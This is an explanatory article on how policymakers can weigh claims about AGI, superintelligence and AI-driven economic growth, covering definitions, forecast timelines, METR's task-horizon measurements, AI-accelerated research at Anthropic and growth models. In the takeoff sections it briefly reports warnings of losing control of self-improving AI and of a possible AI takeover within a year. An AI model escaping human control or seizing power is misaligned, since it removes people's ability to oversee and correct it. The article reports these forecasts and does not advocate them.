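# Claims of Superintelligence and Economic Transformation, and How Policymakers Receive Them

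## What AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading systems of the 2020s are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The heads of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say AI may soon outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Some researchers and heads of government agree. Others think this is much further off, or that such AI would change economies far more slowly than its builders expect.

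Governments have to decide how much to believe claims of superintelligence and economic transformation, and whether to plan schools, budgets and armies around them. These decisions are harder because speakers use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Since September 2026, the United States government has called AI of every kind "Super Intelligence".

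### Two levels of ability and one size of effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. The phrase about economically valuable work comes from the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and it is vague in two places: which tasks count, and how many of them make up "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, adopt roughly this meaning and list several rivals to it. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

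Competing definitions differ mainly in which humans they compare AI with. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which in some surveys means machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person and in others means machines that beat people at every task. A stricter standard, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, requires AI to equal or surpass the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill. Google DeepMind grades systems partly by how independently they can work. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey, the median forecast for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than for "high-level machine intelligence", although a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job.

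Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". A system that matched a good professional in every domain would be AGI but not superintelligence, because it would not greatly exceed human performance. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent either, because it greatly exceeds humans in only one domain.

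Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and they disagree about whether it would take months or decades. Much of the disagreement is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI systems.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than its level of ability. Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters who want something measurable often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of narrower systems might be transformative even if none of them were AGI, while a superintelligence would not be if its makers kept it switched off.

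### Capability, deployment and social change

Two people who agree on a definition can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is when one AI system has a capability, most likely inside the company that built the system, and outsiders may find this hard to verify. The second is deployment, when widely used products and ways of working include the capability. The third is measurable social change, when large-scale effects appear in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

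The gaps between these stages can be long. A company may hold back a finished system for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. After release, the technology still has to spread through firms, households and governments, which economists call diffusion. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first installed electricity. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that AI will be as slow. Software reaches users almost instantly over the internet, ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself.

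Their example of the confusion is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right. Suppose that in December 2030 a laboratory has a system that can do most office work as well as current staff. It tests the system for a year or two, then sells it at a price that only banks and law firms will pay. Insurers refuse to cover the system's mistakes, hospitals wait for their regulator, and the firms that do buy it keep their clerks to check the output, so employment statistics barely move until the mid-2040s. A fifteen-year lag would still be shorter than the one for electricity.

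The two forecasts do conflict if the researcher also believes that AGI would spread through the economy within a year or two. The disagreement is then about how fast AGI would spread, and no definition will settle it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

How much each stage matters to an official depends on their job. A system that could help an attacker break into a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one sells it, whereas a labour ministry can usually watch the employment figures and adjust. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

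### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and reports a few points on the curve. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by the end of 2036 (the 50th percentile) and a 90% chance by the end of 2070 (the 90th percentile). The remaining 10% covers all later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

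People tend to repeat the 50th percentile, or median, as "AGI in 2036", but the forecaster thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive in any single year, including 2036. The forecast is also lopsided, with 40 per cent of the probability falling in the seven years from the end of 2029 to the end of 2036 and the next 40 per cent spread over the following 34 years. A forecaster who sees a 15 per cent chance that AGI never arrives has no 90th percentile to report.

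Medians drift later as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived. Write *F(t)* for the original probability that AGI arrives by the end of year *t*. If 2029 ends without AGI, the probability of arrival by some later year becomes

(*F(t)* − 0.10) / 0.90,

which reaches one half where *F(t)* = 0.55, somewhat after 2036. So a median that slips by a year or so need not mean that progress has disappointed anyone, and a median that stays put for several years means that the forecaster has come to expect AGI sooner than before.

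Survey organisers may report the middle respondent's median date, or they may combine everyone's probability curves into one and report its median. Either way, a single year can hide differences of decades between respondents. The wording of the milestone matters as much as the date. Forecasting platforms, where many people post probabilities, have to write a test that somebody can later check. Sarma and colleagues think that this narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

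### Superhuman at mathematics, unreliable in the office

An AI system could prove theorems that the best mathematicians have failed to prove, yet book the wrong flights and lose track of which invoices it has paid when given a week of ordinary office work. Researchers call this uneven mix of abilities "jagged", and AI may well stay jagged instead of becoming generally competent.

A system that is superhuman at mathematics but fails unpredictably at other work is not AGI in the economic sense, because research mathematics is a small share of paid work and no firm would trust the system with its accounts. It is also not a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. Calling it "superhuman" without adding "at mathematics" would overstate its abilities.

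In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness using a definition of AGI that compares AI with a well-educated adult. They borrowed a standard psychological model of human cognition, split general intelligence into ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted human tests for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with serious gaps in long-term memory. The detailed profile is more useful here than the total, because the average of a high score in mathematics and a low one in memory describes neither ability.

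This case exposes a weakness in the economic definition, which doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Human clerks also pay some invoices twice. If engineers reduced the system's mistakes to the level of a tired clerk, some people could cite the definition to say that it had reached human level at office work. Others could cite the same definition to object that a clerk notices when something looks odd and asks about it, and that a firm depends on this more than on the average number of errors.

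Whether the system is transformative depends on how widely its mathematical skill applies. If the skill carried over into designing better AI, the system might automate much of AI research, even if nobody trusted it with everyday tasks such as managing a travel budget. The consequences could then be very large without AGI in the usual sense. If the skill stayed within pure mathematics, it would transform the field but have little effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of AGI may also pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion.

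### The official "Super Intelligence"

The hardest case for these definitions is an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). In the order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump directed federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". His stated reason was that current systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they named the field seventy years ago. According to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, he had also complained to the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

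The order covers non-statutory documents of the executive branch, including official letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy papers. Agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments whose title follows the new usage.

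Trump's executive order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, describes a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition sets no minimum ability, and on a plain reading it includes a spam filter. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, also concludes that the order changes the government's terminology without changing the range of technologies under federal law.

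An official text can therefore use the phrase without predicting anything. On 3 December 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, published a statement by its chief accountant titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", as Newsroom America reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A reader who knew only Bostrom's meaning might think that company accountants had a superintelligence to use. The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* offers schoolchildren "SI literacy" and applies the new name to a government science programme from November 2025, ten months before the order. The site also has the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", which sounds like a forecast, though by the order's definition the country has had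 Super Intelligence for decades. The simplest check is to replace "Super Intelligence" with "AI" and see whether the sentence still makes a claim about future ability. It sometimes will, if the official has also named a level of performance or a date.

Specialists disliked the change, partly for this reason. Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that the term exaggerates what AI can currently do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing". The Week collected both comments. Lawmakers have meanwhile continued to use the word in something like its older sense. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A reader who applied the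 executive branch's definition to that headline would think they wanted to ban all AI.

The official usage may spread to company documents. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that Trump announced in late November that the SEC would soon make the term mandatory, but that neither the White House nor the agency immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

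The legal meaning may change as well. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him a proposed statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and an assessment of whether it should modify, expand or replace the current definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and no text had been published by early December. Kratsios may still have delivered one, because the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter pointed out. Only Congress can enact a new definition, and a broader or narrower one could change which products fall under the statutes that rely on the current wording.

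## The argument that superintelligence is near

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that "Superintelligence is arriving". He said that coming models could automate AI research and then improve themselves beyond human ability, and warned that people might lose control of the resulting systems. Common Dreams, the progressive news site that reported his post, noted that he used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond the best human minds, whereas the White House now uses the word for all AI.

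Other company heads have given dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of that year, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the same month that "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%.

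Hassabis was forecasting AGI, not superintelligence, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks his company may already have reached AGI. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nine days later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

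Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to found a start-up, disagrees with nearly all of this. He has long argued that larger language models will not reach even human-level intelligence, because learning from text does not teach a system how the physical world works.

The core of the argument dates from 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than they could. The current version starts from a machine that surpasses people only at AI research, and it has four premises:

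1. AI abilities keep rising as companies add computing power ("compute") and improve their methods.
2. AI systems can take over the work of AI research.
3. Better AI then speeds up research by more than shortages of compute, data and experiments slow it down.
4. The gains spread to nearly every other kind of thinking.

If abilities rise and spread but people still have to do the research, superintelligence may still come, only later.

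### Do abilities keep rising?

The most cited evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues proposed measuring a system by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR sets out the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent (a language model with tools for acting on a computer) then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. In simplified form the curve is

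*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

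If the trend continues, a horizon of h hours is 3.6 × log₂(h ÷ 27) months away. A work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months, which puts it in September 2027. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, which puts it in the autumn of 2028. Planners have a reason to watch the earlier date, because Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone assuming a long timeline should reconsider once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself.

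Errors in the horizons hardly affect these dates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the results.

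The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail at half of year-long tasks. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none involves working with anyone else. He concludes that the graph has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

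In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's and Google's published figures on real work that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's. A constant gap of that size would only delay the predicted progress by five doublings, or about 18 months, but Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing.

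In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. So OpenAI's agents now succeed at much longer tasks but are still almost as unreliable on short ones.

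How much that matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a test exposes the mistake within minutes, an engineer can run an agent that succeeds half the time five times and keep an attempt that works. If the mistake only surfaces a month later, the agent may be worse than useless. This evidence suggests that abilities are still rising quickly, but it doesn't support forecasts that equate a work-year horizon with the ability to replace a year of an employee's work.

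### Can AI take over AI research?

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. Until 2026 outsiders had little evidence about this except company statements. Then Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including computing budgets, staff surveys and scores for unreleased models, along with about 15 interviews.

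METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or three times would not be surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes these findings at length. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.)

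METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

Readers cannot check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and would give competitors a road map. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)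 summarises weaknesses that METR itself listed: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

Even taken at face value, the assessment describes AI as an assistant. METR heard that researchers mostly use AI to help with their own projects, though there were some signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon matter more. In casual polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

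Sceptics think human researchers will keep the work that requires judgment, above all choosing which ideas deserve an experiment. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested models' judgment of research ideas in August 2026 with *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would score 50% on average, plus or minus about five points, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

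The test is so small that the drop from 60% could be noise. But a rise to the human level would have been obvious, and it did not happen, even though OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with "High" ability at AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

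A possible reply is that cheap labour can make up for poor judgment, because an agent can try a hundred ideas and keep whichever one raises the score. METR tested something close to this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain in speed, most of it on ideas that fail. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best gained about 1.5% and several gained little or nothing. The best models were cheaper than people only for spending of up to about $3,300. METR published these results in July and stronger models have appeared since, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

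AI has therefore taken over much of the labour of AI research but has not yet shown that it can direct it. Whether the labour alone is enough for a runaway process depends on the next premise.

### Does the feedback outrun the shortages?

If AI systems did all AI research, and systems twice as good did twice as much of it per month, the pace of progress would depend on how much harder each doubling of ability was than the last. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling requires more work than the one before. If it requires 1.5 times as much, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by doublings that take 9 and 6.75. The whole endless series adds up to only 48 months, so ability would grow faster and faster until it reached some physical limit within four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work,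 the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Progress speeds up only if the work required less than doubles each time, and nobody has measured whether this is true of AI research.

The example also assumes that research needs nothing but labour. In practice someone has to wait for experiments to run, and the chips they run on take years to plan and build. Kwa, speaking for himself and not for METR, explains with a simple model why a huge speed-up in coding can yield a small speed-up in research. If AI speeds up a share *c* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest continues at the old pace, the overall speed-up is

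1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

If coding is half the work of research and AI makes it 12 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double research speed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One objection is that the share of the work AI speeds up need not stay at half. If AI made nine tenths of the work 12 times as fast, research would go 5.7 times as fast.

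The remaining tenth might be hard to shift, though, because it would probably consist of running large experiments and deciding which to run. Better judgment would help with both, since a researcher who picks the right experiment the first time needs fewer chips. Fixing the weakness found on *TASTE* would therefore also ease the shortage of compute.

METR looked for obstacles to further progress at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute, experiments or data would block it in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

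The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This finding is in tension with METR's 80% figure but does not quite contradict it. METR set aside training compute, hiring and new data as explanations for the lasting speed-up, but a company can also spend more on computing for experiments and on running its agents. If Imas and Garicano are right, part of the speed-up would fade when budgets stopped growing. This premise has the least public evidence of the four.

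### Do the gains spread to everything else?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Earlier that year, AI helped settle an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years, which Rodriguez cites as an example of the faster pace. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written.

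They come, however, from the field where answers are easiest to check. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a computer can mark the answers instantly, which it cannot do for a hiring decision or a foreign policy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

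METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every field improved at the current rate for software, a field with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be about ten doublings, or three years, behind. The optimists' best answer to this unevenness is that the weaker fields are on the same path, only later. Automated researchers could also develop the training methods those fields lack. This answer fails for any field where progress depends on feedback that takes years to arrive.

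AI models have had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, but 62.7% without OpenAI's own supporting software. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it perfectly around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. The robot's controls may be partly to blame. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten with no change to the model.

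The usual definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive domains, so it requires good judgment but not physical dexterity. So far, however, the evidence of superhuman ability is strongest in subjects where a computer can grade the answers.

### Rapid takeoff, gradual takeoff or lasting bottlenecks

People who accept the whole argument expect a rapid takeoff, lasting months or a few years. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that the world was on course for very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* collects Christiano's view and several others, including the shortened forecasts of the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher that year at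 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

In a gradual takeoff, the feedback is weaker. AI keeps speeding up research, but each newly automated task exposes another that still goes at the old pace. Reaching superintelligence therefore takes many years, which gives people time to react. Altman described something like this in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He believes the takeoff has already begun and will feel smooth to those living through it.

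Those who expect lasting bottlenecks think the process will stall. LeCun thinks the obstacle is the design of language models, and that removing it will take new ideas that more compute cannot supply. Kwa's formula allows a milder version, in which AI takes over half of the research work but never the rest, so AI research stays at about twice its old speed. Superintelligence could still arrive in that case, after decades of human research at that pace.

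METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is consistent with all three. In October 2026, a company whose speed-up was levelling off near twofold would have looked much the same as one on its way to tenfold. A second measurement a year later would probably distinguish them, if Anthropic or a competitor allowed one and let METR publish the evidence.

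## The claim that AI will transform economic growth

World output grows by about 3% a year after inflation, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Some researchers think AI could raise growth to 30% or more a year, which they call explosive growth. Output would then double in under three years. Others expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

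Most forecasts fall in between. The US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, and some economists expect about one point. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects American growth of only 3.5% in 2050, while one of the bolder models projects growth near 10% by 2040. These forecasters mostly share a theory of how economies grow, but they disagree about how much of the economy's work AI will do and how much the remaining work will limit growth.

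### The low estimate: two numbers multiplied

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. Hulten's theorem justifies this shortcut when the changes are small.

Suppose an economy spends $100 to produce its output. The affected tasks make up 4.6% of that, or $4.60, and AI cuts their cost by 14.4%, or 66 cents. The same output now costs $99.34, so productivity has risen by

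0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The gain is less than 0.07 percentage points a year in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that larger gains would need much more reliable AI that could, for example, help doctors diagnose patients, and not "gimmicks" such as models that write Shakespearean sonnets.

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by multiplying two estimates, that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of those within the decade. If firms found it profitable to automate all the tasks AI could affect, the gain would be about 2.9%. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices, arrived at 0.7 points *a year*, ten times his figure. The method is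 sound for small changes, but the answer depends almost entirely on two inputs that nobody knows well.

Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on studies of early generative AI tools, and AI has since progressed from helping with a paragraph to completing a day's programming. His calculation also counts only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out AI that invents products or speeds up research, so judging how likely explosive growth is requires a different model, one that allows for such growth.

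### The high estimate: labour that a company can build

Economists often describe an economy with an equation like this one:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 23%. Because of these diminishing returns, no country can grow quickly forever just by saving and building. Investment adds machines but not workers, so the country eventually has more machines than its people can use.

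If AI can do anything a worker can, a company that wants more labour can buy more computers. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since 2^0.3 × 2^0.7 = 2, and the company can keep doing this without diminishing returns. Growth then depends on how much of its output society reinvests and how much an AI worker costs to build.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put numbers on this. In their model growth exceeds 30% a year if

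*c* ≤ *r*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *c* is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and *r* is the share of output that society saves and invests. From hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put *c* at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% is then just enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. The result needs no technical progress after the AI workers arrive.

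The 30% estimate depends on AI workers costing roughly $15,000 each. Growth in the model is proportional to *c*^−0.7, so at $60,000 per AI worker it would be about 11%, and estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain by much more than a factor of four. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that equipment wears out at far less than 30% a year. If AI hardware lost a fifth of its value every year and other capital a twentieth, the same equations would give growth of about 15%. On the other hand, they hold hardware prices constant, though those prices have been falling for decades. I would not read the model as evidence for 30% in particular, but it is hard to choose plausible inputs that bring growth back to 3% once AI can replace workers everywhere.

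A second feedback makes growth accelerate. Higher output pays for more research, and research raises *A*. Good ideas get harder to find, and estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that 1% more research effort eventually raises American productivity by only about 0.32%. But if society doubles its machines, AI workers and research together, the extra machines and workers double output, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by a further 2^0.32, or 1.25, making output 2.5 times as large. The next doubling is therefore easier to pay for than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates if doubling the machines and AI workers alone would raise output by as little as 60%.

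Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report, summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, that such a feedback loop has operated before. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over the centuries. The loop stopped around 1900 because richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, since their numbers would rise with output. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against confidence in this estimate because it extrapolates the models far beyond the data behind them.

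The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed many models of this kind and found that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth. Automating research and development would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This matters for the argument about self-improving AI because a company could automate all of its own research while most of the economy stayed the same.

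*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much weaker requirement for explosive growth. In its simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the research tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Better software makes other research more productive, and the extra output funds still more research. The equations reach infinite output, a "singularity", which is impossible in a real economy. The result is best read as growth that keeps accelerating until something the equations omit stops it.

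### The bottleneck objection

Even if AI gave a hospital unlimited free diagnoses, the hospital would still need nurses, beds and people to repair its lifts. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both of Stanford, call tasks like nursing and repair weak links, and think they will restrain economic growth for decades.

How much they restrain it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would be enough for unlimited output. Below 1, the scarce tasks set a ceiling. The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5. Divide the economy's tasks into two groups with outputs *X* and *Z*, and total output *Y* follows

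1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*,

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. If the first group accounts for a share *s* of all costs, then *a*/*X* makes up a share *s* of the right-hand side. Suppose AI makes the first group free and unlimited. *X* becomes infinite and *a*/*X* vanishes. If the inputs to the second group stay as they were, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old size, and output is multiplied by

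1 / (1 − *s*).

Kwa's formula for AI research gives the same result when coding becomes infinitely fast. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Making half of all tasks free would double output. Jones and Tonetti also consider the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making this work free would raise output by 50% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by 18% if it is 0.3, the value they prefer.

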